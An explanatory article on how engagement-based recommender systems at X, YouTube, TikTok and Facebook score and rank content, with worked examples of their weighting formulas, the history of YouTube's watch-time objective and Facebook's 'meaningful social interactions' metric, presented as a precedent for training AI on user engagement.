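# Engagement-optimized recommender systems as a precedent for training AI to influence people

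## What does it mean to rank content by engagement?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as videos or posts, for each user. YouTube, Facebook, TikTok and X (Twitter until July 2023) all use one to fill the main screens of their apps. These systems rely largely on engagement-based ranking, in which a model predicts how a user will respond to each item (clicking, watching, liking, replying, sharing) and the software puts the items with the highest predicted engagement at the top. The older alternative is the chronological feed, which lists posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first.

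Recommenders choose much of what billions of people see. Platforms can't directly measure whether a post benefited its reader, so they use clicks and viewing time as proxies. Developers of large language models face a similar choice when they train on users' approval, engagement or measured changes of opinion, and the history of recommenders is a precedent for what can follow.

### From millions of posts to one screen

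Running the best model on every post for every user each time an app opens would take too much compute for any platform, so recommenders work in two stages. Candidate generation uses fast methods to narrow millions of items to hundreds or a few thousand. Ranking then runs a larger, slower model on only those candidates and sorts them by score.

X offers the best-documented example, because the company has published parts of its code several times since March 2023. Its software starts from more than 100 million posts and keeps about 1,500, according to Business Today's *Decoding X's algorithm* (2026). *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes the 2023 system step by step. About half of the candidates came from accounts the user followed. The rest came from accounts the user didn't follow, which the software found through communities of shared interest and chains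 of past interactions. A simple statistical model, the Light Ranker, thinned out this pool. A neural network called the Heavy Ranker then used several thousand facts about the user, the author, the post and earlier engagement to estimate the probabilities that the user would like each remaining post, retweet it, reply to it, and so on.

In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the company's 2025 code and found that it filters posts before and after ranking them, removing those that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe. A last step mixes in advertisements.

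### The scoring formula

The ranking stage has to turn many predictions into one number. X does this with a weighted sum:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability that this user will take a certain action on this post, and each w is the weight of that action. The model learns the probabilities from past behavior. The company chooses the weights, deciding how much a like or a reply should count.

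Twitter kept the weights in a separate file because its staff adjusted them often, as Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pointed out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (2023). The file had already changed once by the time he wrote, and Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the values after that change. X published a new version of its code in January 2026 without the weights, as VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* noted. X added a working set on 13 August 2026, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like", 2026). The most detailed guides to the August values are from two minor sites, JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* and The Space Lab's *X Phoenix Algorithm 2026 Just Revealed What Gets Reach*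 (2026). They agree with each other, and Li and Gao report the same weight for replies.

Suppose that post A explains how to fix a bicycle brake and post B mocks a political party. The weights below are X's own, but the probabilities are made up for one imaginary user.

| Action | Weight, 2023 | Weight, August 2026 | Probability, post A | Probability, post B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
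| Repost (retweet) | 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Copying the link | none | 20 | 0.015 | 0.001 |

With the 2023 weights:

- Post A: (0.5 × 0.20) + (1 × 0.02) + (13.5 × 0.005) = 0.1875
- Post B: (0.5 × 0.05) + (1 × 0.01) + (13.5 × 0.05) = 0.71

The jab wins by almost four to one, although the user is four times as likely to like the bicycle post. With the August 2026 weights the order flips:

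- Post A: 0.10 + 0.02 + 0.025 + 0.30 = 0.445
- Post B: 0.025 + 0.01 + 0.25 + 0.02 = 0.305

Nothing about the posts or the user has changed between the two calculations. Negative weights can matter even more. Reporting a post carries a weight of −234 in the August release, so a one-in-a-thousand chance that this user reports post B would bring it down from 0.305 to 0.071. (The 2023 formula also gave negative feedback a high weight, so a full calculation would include such terms in both years.)

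JOPR explains that each weight multiplies the predicted probability that one specific viewer will take an action, and that the formula doesn't count the likes or reports a post has already received. A claim that spread after the August release, that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5), wrongly treats the weights as points. Reports are also far rarer than likes, so they need a large weight for their tiny probability to affect the score.

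The system also adjusts the sum to get the final score. In the August 2026 code, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, which stops one prolific account from filling the screen. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%.

The bicycle example may overstate how much a change of weights matters in practice. Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 ranker on a collection of tweets about the 2024 US election and swapped in the August 2026 weights. The order of the posts hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.995, where 1 means an identical order. But their analysis covers only likes, retweets, replies and quotes, so it omits copied links, which have the largest positive weight in the new release. Li and Gao put more emphasis on the effect of adding the predictions together. A high prediction for one action makes up for a low prediction for another,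 so a post can rank high on predicted likes and retweets even if hardly any replies are predicted.

Outsiders still cannot use the published code to work out what a given user will see. Twitter withheld the trained models in 2023 because releasing them would have violated users' privacy. In the 2025 code, Bekavac and Mayer counted 13 places where live code depends on a model, service, list or setting that the release does not contain. The August 2026 release filled some of the gaps, but X withheld the systems that use Grok, its language model, to predict whether a post breaks the rules, according to Kumari's report at the time, *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*.

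### Why platforms use a stand-in for value

Platforms usually describe their goal as value to the user. *The 2021 RecSys Challenge Dataset* (2021), which presents Twitter data for a prediction contest, says the ranked timeline is sorted by predicted "value for the user". It defines engagement as a like, reply, retweet or quote. A paper for the previous year's contest, *Privacy-Aware Recommender Systems Challenge on Twitter's Home Timeline* (2020), states the assumption that links value to engagement, which is that "the user interacts with the content if they value it".

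This makes engagement a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that a company optimizes in place of a goal it cannot measure directly. Value is hard to measure because it has no agreed unit, it may only become apparent weeks later, and most people will not answer a survey about every post. But companies already log behavior billions of times a day, for nearly every user and item. Ranking by behavior treats revealed preference (what users seem to want, judging by their clicks and viewing) as a guide to what they want overall. Revealed preference can differ from stated preference, which is what users say they want to see when asked.

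The assumption has some basis, since people tend to click on things that interest them. In a 2019 post on the blog of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, Twitter reported that both its metrics and its user surveys showed higher satisfaction when the best tweets came first, and that people were more likely to come back. This is a company's account of its own product, but it shows that Twitter checked the proxy against users' survey answers.

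Ranking by engagement makes engagement a target, and a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target, which is known as Goodhart's law. Part of the reason is statistical. Suppose a post's engagement score is the sum of its value to the user and everything else that provokes a reaction, such as shock or irritation. If these two parts are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally, a post that scores 4 points above average is, on average, only 2 points above average in value. A post that scores 1 point above average is half a point above in value. High-scoring posts are still more valuable than average, but the highest scores overstate value the most, and a feed is made up of the posts with the highest scores. The result is worse if irritating posts also tend to be less valuable.

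Authors also adapt to how posts are ranked. In the same month that X published its new weights, The Space Lab advised creators to make posts that people will send, quote or discuss, "instead of treating Likes as the finish line". Copied links may have been a good sign of a useful post when nobody was trying to get them, but once authors write with that aim, they also reflect skill at getting links copied.

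### Four claims that need separate evidence

Arguments about recommender systems often run together four different things:

- what the system optimizes, which means the predictions and the weights;
- what it shows, meaning the items that appear on users' screens;
- what people consume, meaning the items they go on to watch or read;
- what people come to believe, including how they feel about other groups.

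A change in any one of these does not always lead to a corresponding change in the next. In 2023 Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four. Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, warned against concluding that those posts reached two to four times as many people. The increase could have been smaller or larger, because reach depends on how users react and how those reactions then affect the ranking.

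Consumption can also have causes outside the recommender. According to early accounts, YouTube's recommendations led viewers to extreme videos. Later studies found that viewers often arrived through subscriptions and links from other sites, according to the summary in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). Someone who watches a video may also reject its message, or may have agreed with it for years. Evidence for one of the four claims is therefore not evidence for the next. For example, researchers who record only which posts appeared on a screen cannot tell what anyone thought of them.

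### How to read the studies

In a randomized experiment, researchers assign people to conditions by chance, for example half to an engagement-ranked feed and half to a chronological one. The two groups then differ on average only in their feeds, so if their later survey answers differ by more than chance would explain, the feed is the cause. This is the strongest design for questions about belief, but it is limited for social media because it usually changes only some users' feeds for some weeks, while everyone else's feeds and what authors choose to write stay the same.

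Some audits use automated accounts, often called sock puppets, that pose as users. Researchers have them watch or follow chosen items and record what the platform recommends next. Because no human makes choices during the audit, the method isolates the software's contribution to what appears on the screen. But programs have no opinions to change, and their viewing habits may not resemble any real person's. Other audits study real users. Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten newest from accounts they followed. Audits very rarely inspect source code. Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of 176 algorithm audits, of which only one did.

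In an observational study, researchers record people's behavior without intervening in it. Such a study can cover huge numbers of users in ordinary life over many years. But it is hard to separate the effect of a recommendation from the user's existing taste, because the system recommends more football to people who already like football.

Studies use different scales, so they often report effects in standard deviations (SD), the typical spread of a measure across people or, in some audits, across posts. Milli and colleagues found that tweets in the engagement-ranked timeline expressed 0.47 SD more anger than tweets in the chronological one. If anger followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological tweets. With an effect of 0.1 SD, that figure would be 54%, and with no effect it would be 50%. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 SD is small, 0.5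 is medium and 0.8 is large.

A result that is not statistically significant does not prove that the effect is zero. The confidence interval, the range of effects compatible with the data, is more informative. An interval from −0.02 to 0.02 SD rules out a sizeable effect, but one from −0.3 to 0.3 SD rules out very little.

Many experiments on political belief measure affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. It differs from policy disagreement, since two people can hold nearly the same views on taxes and still despise each other's party. The standard tool is the feeling thermometer, a survey question in which respondents rate a party or group from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), with 50 as neutral. Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 25 has a gap of 55 points. If a different feed raised the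 second rating to 27, the gap would shrink to 53. If the gap has a standard deviation (SD) of 25 points across respondents, that 2-point change is 0.08 SD.

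## How did YouTube and TikTok come to optimize viewing time?

YouTube has changed the objective of its recommender several times since 2011, usually after its engineers found that the old measure rewarded videos people did not want. They replaced clicks with viewing time in 2012, and later added survey answers, likes and human evaluators' judgments. TikTok's engineers also included viewing time in their ranking formula, according to an internal document that the New York Times obtained in 2021.

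### Clicks, thumbnails and "reply girls"

In 2008 YouTube ranked videos by popularity and listed the most popular on a single "Trending" page. Few people watched those videos, and most viewing came from searches and shared links, as Cristos Goodrow, the company's vice president of engineering, recalled in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), a YouTube blog post. Goodrow took over search and recommendations in early 2011. His team used machine learning to maximize clicks, and views rose sharply, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015).

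Viewers see only a title and a thumbnail (the still image that represents a video) before they click, so a click mostly measures how appealing those two are. Goodrow gave the example of someone looking for footage of a recent fight. The thumbnail shows a punch and the title mentions a knockout, but the video is of a man in his living room talking about the fight. The viewer leaves and tries another video, which is more of the same. If the viewer needs five clicks to find the footage, a system that counts views records five successes, compared with one if the first click had led to it.

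In early 2012 some uploaders, later known as "reply girls", found a second weakness. YouTube let users post a video as a response to another, and it weighted these responses so heavily that they appeared almost automatically at the top of the suggestions next to the original. Alejandra Gaitan, whose channel was called "thereplygirl", and others uploaded short, sometimes irrelevant comments on popular videos, with thumbnails that showed their cleavage. Many viewers clicked "dislike", but the software counted dislikes as engagement and ranked the videos higher. Gaitan could make money even if viewers didn't enjoy a video or soon stopped watching, reportedly around $100 from a typical reply and close to $1,000 from some of the popular ones.

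### The switch to watch time

On 15 March 2012 YouTube made watch time, the time people spend viewing, the main factor in its recommendations. Daily views fell by about 20% at once. Gaitan worried that the change would "kill almost every reply channel", which was what YouTube intended. Another uploader phoned Goodrow to complain that he had quit his job to make videos and could no longer pay his mortgage. (Goodrow told Business Insider that the man's videos were misleading.)

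The number of visitors held steady and total watch time rose, so the lost views were mostly unnecessary clicks. By May, average watch time was four minutes, up from one minute a year earlier. Not all of that increase can be attributed to the switch, because ten of those twelve months came before it.

In *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, a post from August 2012, YouTube explained that it also counted what people watched next. For example, a viewer who finishes a two-minute clip and then leaves the site adds two minutes. Someone who watches four minutes of a ten-minute video and then two five-minute videos adds 14 minutes, despite not finishing the first one. Some creators had been shortening their videos to raise the percentage watched, and others had been lengthening them to collect more minutes. YouTube warned that both tactics could backfire.

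YouTube said it trusted the new measure because "If viewers are watching more YouTube, it signals to us that they're happier". In the same post, it pointed out that more viewing meant more revenue for its partners. Longer visits also gave YouTube more chances to show advertisements. By 2015 the company was reporting that watch time was growing by 50% a year. This growth shows that the engineers were good at increasing watch time, but it is weak evidence that viewers were happier, because watch time was by then the target. People can also keep watching out of habit, or because the next video has already started.

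### How the 2016 model learned expected watch time

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) described the models behind the new objective. The system had the usual two stages, candidate generation and ranking. The ranking model predicted minutes of viewing using a method designed for yes-or-no questions.

That method is logistic regression. It learns from impressions, the occasions when the software shows a user a video's thumbnail. Each impression either leads to a click or doesn't, and the model learns the odds of a click, meaning the number of clicks divided by the number of non-clicks. If 1,000 impressions lead to 50 clicks, the odds are 50/950, or about 0.05.

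YouTube's engineers kept the method and changed how much each example counts. A clicked impression counts as much as the time the user then spent watching, and an unclicked impression counts as 1. The odds become:

odds = (T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₖ) / (N − k)

N is the number of impressions, k is the number of clicks, and each T is the watch time after one click. If all 50 viewers in the example watch for 4 minutes, the clicked impressions have a total weight of 200 and the other 950 have a total weight of 950, so the odds are 200/950 = 0.21. The true average is 200 minutes over 1,000 impressions, or 0.20 minutes (12 seconds) per impression. The odds the model learns are therefore very close to expected watch time, even though it isn't trained to predict a duration.

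The odds equal the true average divided by (1 − P), where P is the share of impressions that lead to a click. When P is 5%, the odds are about 5% too high, so the approximation works only when clicks are rare. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* checks this with simulated data. At a click rate of 0.1%, the estimate matched the true average of 0.058, but at 50% it was 12.6, twice the true average of 6.3.

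In practice the model uses facts about the user and the video to estimate the odds for each combination of the two, rather than one figure per video. The same reasoning applies to each estimate.

Two hypothetical videos show how the new weights affect the ranking. Both appear as search results or suggestions for people who want highlights of a tennis match.

| | Fan talking about the match, misleading thumbnail | Actual highlights |
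|---|---|---|
| Clicks per 1,000 impressions | 100 | 40 |
| Average minutes watched after a click | 0.5 | 6 |
| Ordinary odds (clicks) | 100/900 = 0.11 | 40/960 = 0.04 |
| Weighted odds (watch time) | 50/900 = 0.06 | 240/960 = 0.25 |

A system that ranks by clicks puts the misleading video first. With watch-time weights, the highlights win by more than four to one.

The weights do not distinguish minutes that people valued from minutes they didn't. A three-minute video that explains how to fix a tap will rank below a rambling twelve-minute one if the same number of people click on each and most of them sit through it. Todd Beaupré, who runs growth and discovery at YouTube, has described viewers who stay with a video for a payoff that never comes, according to PPC Land's *subscribers skip 90 of uploads in their feed youtube director says*. Testing a new model before release would not necessarily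 expose the problem either, because YouTube relied on live experiments that also compared measures of behavior, such as clicks and watch time (Covington et al., 2016).

### Surveys and the 2019 model

Goodrow later admitted that "not all watchtime is equal". He had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube started asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counted only the time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime".

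Few people answer surveys, so the company trained a model to predict how each viewer would have rated each video they watched. Suppose the model predicts a 30% chance of a high rating for a 20-minute viewing and a 90% chance for an 8-minute viewing. The expected valued watch time is 6 minutes for the longer viewing and 7.2 minutes for the shorter, so the shorter viewing now scores higher.

YouTube checks its model's predictions against some survey answers that it keeps out of the training data. This shows whether the model can predict the answers of people who respond to surveys, but not whether people who ignore surveys feel differently. The shortage of answers is still a problem for the whole industry. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reviews research on video recommendation, describes survey signals as extremely sparse,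 and finds that most methods still depend on behavioral proxies, strong causal assumptions, or data collected in advance.

Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, described a ranking model with several objectives. Google's engineers sorted these into two groups:

- engagement objectives, such as clicks and how much of a recommended video people watch
- satisfaction objectives, such as likes and ratings.

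The model predicts all of them for a few hundred candidates. It uses a single neural network because what the network learns about clicks can help it predict likes. But the objectives can conflict, as when people click on a video that few of them go on to like, and using the same network for every prediction can then make some predictions worse. The engineers therefore divided part of the network into several smaller networks, called experts. For each objective, a separate component called a gate learns how much to use each expert. For example, the prediction for likes can draw mainly on one expert, while the prediction for clicks draws on another.

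The software then combines the predictions into a single score, as X's does. The engineers tuned the weight of each prediction by hand (Elfrink, 2019, *How YouTube is Recommending Your Next Video*).

Zhao and colleagues also tried to correct for the effects of the system's own rankings. People click more on whatever is at the top of a list. If a model counts all those clicks as evidence of interest, it will keep ranking the same videos high, and the clicks they get there will reinforce its predictions. To reduce this feedback loop, the engineers added a small separate network that receives information such as the video's position on the screen. This network learns how much position affects clicks, so that the main network can learn the effect of the video itself.

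*YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) reported that YouTube had introduced two internal measures over the previous two years. One covered all time spent on the site, including reading and writing comments. The other, "quality watch time", was meant to identify videos that did more than keep people on their phones, but the company had not yet decided how to calculate it.

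Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher who studies YouTube, told Bergen and Shaw that viewers' approval might not solve the problem because most people who watch a channel already like it. Red Ice TV, a political channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy, had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes on its five latest videos. Viewers can also organize to dislike a video, as many did with YouTube's own review of the year in December 2018. Likes and surveys can correct for videos that disappoint the people who click on them, but they do much less about false or hateful videos that please their audience.

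### TikTok's formula

In December 2021, the New York Times obtained a document titled "TikTok Algo 101", which engineers in Beijing at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, had written to explain recommendations to employees without technical training. *How TikTok reads your mind*, Smith's article about the document for the newspaper, listed four goals: "user value," "long-term user value," "creator value," and "platform value." The "ultimate goal" was to increase the number of daily users by getting people to come back and spend more time in the app, according to the news site Protocol's summary, quoted in *The suprisingly familiar character of the TikTok algorithm* (Carrigan, 2021).

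The document gave this formula for a video's score:

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

The newspaper did not define the terms. The likely reading, given in *what makes tiktok tick*, is that P is a predicted probability and V is a weight, as in X's formula, and E is the expected viewing time.

Three of the terms contain a probability, which can't be higher than 1, but playtime is an amount of time. V(playtime) therefore sets how much a second of viewing counts relative to the other terms. If TikTok valued a like 20 times as much as a second of viewing, raising the chance of a like by 5 percentage points would add as much to the score as one extra second, since 0.05 × 20 = 1. The published formula doesn't include the real values, so the document doesn't show how much viewing time dominated the score. Gizmodo reported that the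 document also calls the equation "highly simplified".

Julian McAuley, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego who read the document for the New York Times, called the method "totally reasonable, but traditional stuff". He thought TikTok's advantage came from its huge amount of data, its very engaged users and a setting where people are happy to let software choose for them. FlowingData's *tiktok algorithms work because of a lot of data* (2021) reproduces his comments.

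### Why short videos teach a system quickly

The recommender gets so much data partly because the videos are short. In the time it takes to watch one ten-minute video, a person can watch 40 clips of 15 seconds each, which gives the recommender 40 viewings to learn from instead of one. For each clip, the software records whether the person watched to the end, watched again or swiped away.

TikTok's layout also makes it easier to tell when a user isn't interested. On a page full of thumbnails, the user may never have noticed a video they didn't click. TikTok fills the screen with one video at a time and starts playing it, so swiping away after two seconds is fairly clear evidence of a lack of interest. But because the video starts automatically, a view is almost no evidence that the user chose it. YouTube Shorts, YouTube's short-video feed, averages 200 billion views a day, and YouTube counts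 a view as soon as a video appears on the screen, according to Digiday. YouTube's 2016 method for estimating watch time also fails if nearly every impression counts as a play, because it needs clicks to be rare. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* mentions that TikTok-like apps can get around this by replacing the click with a rarer event, such as watching for longer than a set time.

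Fast feedback is most useful if the model can learn from it quickly. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that ByteDance built for this purpose and uses in BytePlus Recommend, a product it sells to other businesses. The paper does not mention TikTok, so it is evidence of ByteDance's methods but only indirect evidence of how TikTok works.

The problem they wanted to solve is called concept drift, which means that the patterns in the data change over time. Language changes slowly, but a person who was interested in football a minute ago may now want recipes. A company that trains its model once a day on stored data, known as batch training, is always working with yesterday's patterns. Monolith starts with batch training and then carries on learning while people use the service:

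1. The software records each action, such as a click or a like, and matches it with the facts about the user and the item that the model had at the time.
2. It turns each match into a training example and uses it to update a training copy of the model.
3. About once a minute, it sends the changes to the copy that makes the live recommendations.

These models can take up several terabytes, far too much to send every minute. Most of that is embeddings, lists of numbers that represent individual users and items. Only a small fraction of them change in any one minute. Liu and colleagues calculated that updating 100,000 embeddings would require sending about 400 megabytes. The rest of the model changes more slowly, so ByteDance updated it once a day, when traffic was lowest.

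The evidence that frequent updates help comes from advertising. Liu and colleagues compared update intervals on a public advertising dataset. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen clicked item higher than a randomly chosen unclicked one. Guessing gives 50%. Batch training reached about 79.4%, updating every five hours reached 79.66%, and updating every 30 minutes reached 79.80%. In a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, they reported a much larger improvement, between 14% and 18% on each of seven days. They don't explain why the two results are so far apart. Both favor frequent updates, but neither measures whether people got more value from what they saw.

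### What YouTube's system looked like by 2025

YouTube has since replaced its old ranking formula with a learned one. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, described a small neural network that takes the predictions about clicks, watch time and so on and learns how to combine them. YouTube launched it first on the page where people watch videos, and then on the home page and Shorts. It orders videos by this score:

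score = [P(click) / (P(click) + P(leave))] × lift

P(click) is the chance that the user clicks on the video when looking at it, and P(leave) is the chance that the user gives up on the list at that point. Lift is the future satisfaction YouTube expects the user to have if they click, minus what it expects if they leave. YouTube subtracts the second amount because a user who leaves one page may come back later through another.

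Suppose video A has a 10% chance of a click, a 10% chance of making the user leave, and a lift of 2. Its score is 0.5 × 2 = 1. Video B has a 6% chance of a click, a 2% chance of making the user leave, and a lift of 1.6. Its score is 0.75 × 1.6 = 1.2, so B goes first, although A would get more clicks and each click on A would be worth more.

In live tests lasting weeks, the first version improved YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21%, and accounting for users who leave added another 0.66%. In a further test, the engineers stopped subtracting the value of leaving. The satisfaction they credited to the watch page rose by 0.2%, but total satisfaction across YouTube fell by 0.46%. A team responsible only for the watch page could have mistaken this for an improvement.

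YouTube brought language models into the other stage, candidate generation. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes how staff at YouTube and Google DeepMind adapted a language model to suggest videos, and reports that YouTube was already using the system for both long and short videos. A language model works with tokens, the pieces of text it reads and writes. The team gave each video a short sequence of new tokens, called a Semantic ID, based on its images, sound and text. Similar videos get similar IDs, and so do videos that people often watch together.

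The team then trained the model further on a mixture of two kinds of data. Half of the examples were viewing histories, including how much of each video people watched. The other half linked the IDs to titles, descriptions, speech transcripts and other information about the videos. In the last step, the team trained the model to generate the ID of the next video a user clicked. Engineers scored each click with a hand-designed reward formula, and clicks with higher scores appeared more often in training. The finished model takes a user's history and generates several IDs, which the software looks up in a collection of billions of videos. Under 5% of the generated IDs match no real video.

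According to Search Engine Journal's *How YouTube's Recommendation System Works In 2025*, Beaupré compared the change to cooking. The older system memorized recipes, meaning which videos tended to suit which viewers, while the newer one should be "more like the expert chef" and understand the ingredients. Knowing what a video contains helps with new uploads, which nobody has watched yet, but it doesn't change the definition of success. PLUM is still trained on clicks, and the hand-designed reward determines which clicks matter most.

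### Did these systems have a "model of content quality"?

YouTube's watch-time objective had no model of content quality. The 2016 training weights contained only minutes watched, so a false video and an accurate one with the same clicks and viewing time counted equally. TikTok's published formula has no term for quality either, but it is a simplified version written for colleagues, so it doesn't rule out other checks elsewhere in the system.

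The claim is wrong as a description of YouTube's whole system from 2011 onwards, because YouTube added several judgments of quality around the ranking objective and, later, inside it. Most of the dates below come from Goodrow's post, and the date for satisfaction comes from a spokeswoman whom Bergen and Shaw quoted.

| Year | What YouTube added | What it judged |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Classifiers that kept racy or violent videos out of recommendations | Suitability |
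| 2015 | Demotion of sensational tabloid videos on home pages | Style and tone |
| 2016 | Removal from recommendations of videos likely to show minors in risky situations | Safety |
| 2016 | A "focus on satisfaction", using surveys, shares, likes and dislikes | Viewers' own opinion |
| 2019 | Demotion of "borderline" videos | Accuracy and potential harm |

YouTube's early classifiers, models that sort videos into categories, could detect nudity or violence but did not assess whether a video was true. YouTube began to address this only in 2019, seven years after the switch to watch time, when it started demoting borderline content. These are videos that come close to breaking its rules without doing so, such as those claiming that the moon landing was faked or that orange juice can cure cancer.

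Software alone could not make this judgment at the time. Reza Zadeh, who runs a video-analysis company, told Bergen and Shaw that programs could find every video about the moon landing but struggled to tell which ones denied it. YouTube therefore hired people to rate videos according to published guidelines. These evaluators consider whether a video is inaccurate, misleading, intolerant or potentially harmful, and they consult experts such as doctors on medical topics. YouTube trains a model on their ratings and uses it to rate every video on the site. Evaluators also rate how authoritative a video is, based on the speaker's reputation and the expertise the topic requires. Videos with high authority scores rank higher, but only for news and information. For music and entertainment, which most people come to YouTube for, the company still relies on clicks, watch time, surveys and likes.

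Goodrow wrote that surveys were not enough, because someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, and YouTube still doesn't want to recommend it. The evaluators' ratings can therefore override the engagement signals.

YouTube reported that the 2019 change cut US watch time of borderline videos by 70%, counting only videos that people reached through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to. The figure leaves out viewing through subscriptions, searches and links. YouTube also decided which videos counted as borderline and did the measuring itself. These figures don't show whether its recommendations had been leading people to more extreme views.

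Another of Goodrow's figures suggests that quality and viewing time conflict less than critics often assume. When YouTube demoted tabloid videos, total watch time over two and a half months was 0.5% higher than when it set no limits. This may be because such videos hold people's attention on the day but make them less likely to return. If so, a model that predicts the minutes from each recommendation separately would not have accounted for the lost viewing, and YouTube discovered it only because someone had decided to demote the videos for reasons other than watch time.

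## What happened when Facebook ranked posts by "meaningful" interaction?

In January 2018 Facebook began ranking posts in the News Feed, its main screen, by a new metric called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). YouTube had chosen viewing time as its main stand-in for value, but Facebook's managers had come to think that their own ranking gave time too much weight. Under MSI, posts instead earned points for comments, shares and reactions, with fewer points when these came from strangers. Facebook surveyed tens of thousands of users before setting the point values. Within a year, its own researchers were warning that the new ranking rewarded angry posts and gave publishers an incentive to write more of them.

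Much of what outsiders know about MSI comes from documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked in 2021. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, Wall Street Journal, September 2021) described internal memos about the change. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Metz, CNN, October 2021) added details.

### Two reasons for the change

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, gave users' well-being as the reason for the change. Research suggested that passively consuming media, especially video, was worse for people than interacting with friends. In a post that Fortune (2018) quoted, he told his product teams to stop focusing on relevant content and to aim for more meaningful interactions. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

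The leaked documents contain a second reason for the change. Comments, likes and reshares fell throughout 2017. People had been posting less about their own lives for years, and nothing Facebook tried had stopped that. Staff feared that users might eventually leave. One data scientist wrote in 2020 that the teams studying the decline "never really figured out why", though they suspected that professional videos were part of the problem.

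Both reasons supported the same change. In an internal training video, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies, then added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. The two reasons conflict only when a change would improve the feed but reduce interactions. Zuckerberg had to decide on such a change in 2020.

### How the points worked

Facebook's staff built the first version in just over a month. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also used experiments in which some posts got slightly more likes or comments than usual to predict how many more posts people would write. Some of the weight on a comment therefore reflected how well comments encourage people to keep posting, which affects Facebook's supply of posts but is a poor guide to whether readers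 benefit.

These were the points in the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji (such as "love", "haha" or "angry"), or a reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 according to Metz, 30 according to Hagey and Horwitz |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook counted a comment as "significant" if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words, so "You are a complete idiot" qualified but "Congratulations!" did not. It then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

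Suppose that one user posts a holiday photo and another posts an attack on a politician. Leaving the multipliers out:

- The photo gets 200 likes: 200 × 1 = 200 points.
- The attack gets 20 likes, 20 angry reactions and 10 significant comments: (20 × 1) + (20 × 5) + (10 × 30) = 420 points.

The attack scores more than twice as much as the photo with a quarter as many responses, and it would do so even if all ten comments were insults. The multipliers help only in some cases. If friends liked the photo and strangers argued about the politician, the attack would drop to 126 points and score lower than the photo. If members of the same group were arguing, it would get 210 points and still score higher.

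Facebook couldn't count the responses to a post before showing it to anyone. Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, said in January 2018 that the software would predict which posts a user might want to interact with friends about and show those higher. The totals above therefore represent expected points, as in X's formula.

The survey had also found that many people placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an interaction between the sharer and the sharer's friends. Facebook still gave a reshare with a few added words as many points as a significant comment. Jenna Burrell of Data & Society, a research nonprofit, told Metz that the research seemed limited, since the document didn't mention asking users about the content of posts or comments.

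### What Facebook's researchers found

In tests in August 2018, the change slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day, as the business wanted. Users also found posts shared by close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while Metz cites a 2019 research note in which time spent looking at the News Feed rose. Both could be true, since people can also spend time on other parts of Facebook.

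When Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many felt that the quality of their feeds had gone down. The published accounts don't give the number of people or a comparison group, so the size of the drop is unknown. Still, the result counts against a metric that Facebook had designed to capture value, because interactions improved even as users judged their feeds to be getting worse.

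That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook to complain. A BuzzFeed post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race or criticizing BuzzFeed. If Facebook counted every comment as significant, the comments alone earned the post 480,000 points before multipliers. BuzzFeed's articles on animals and self-care did much worse, and Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

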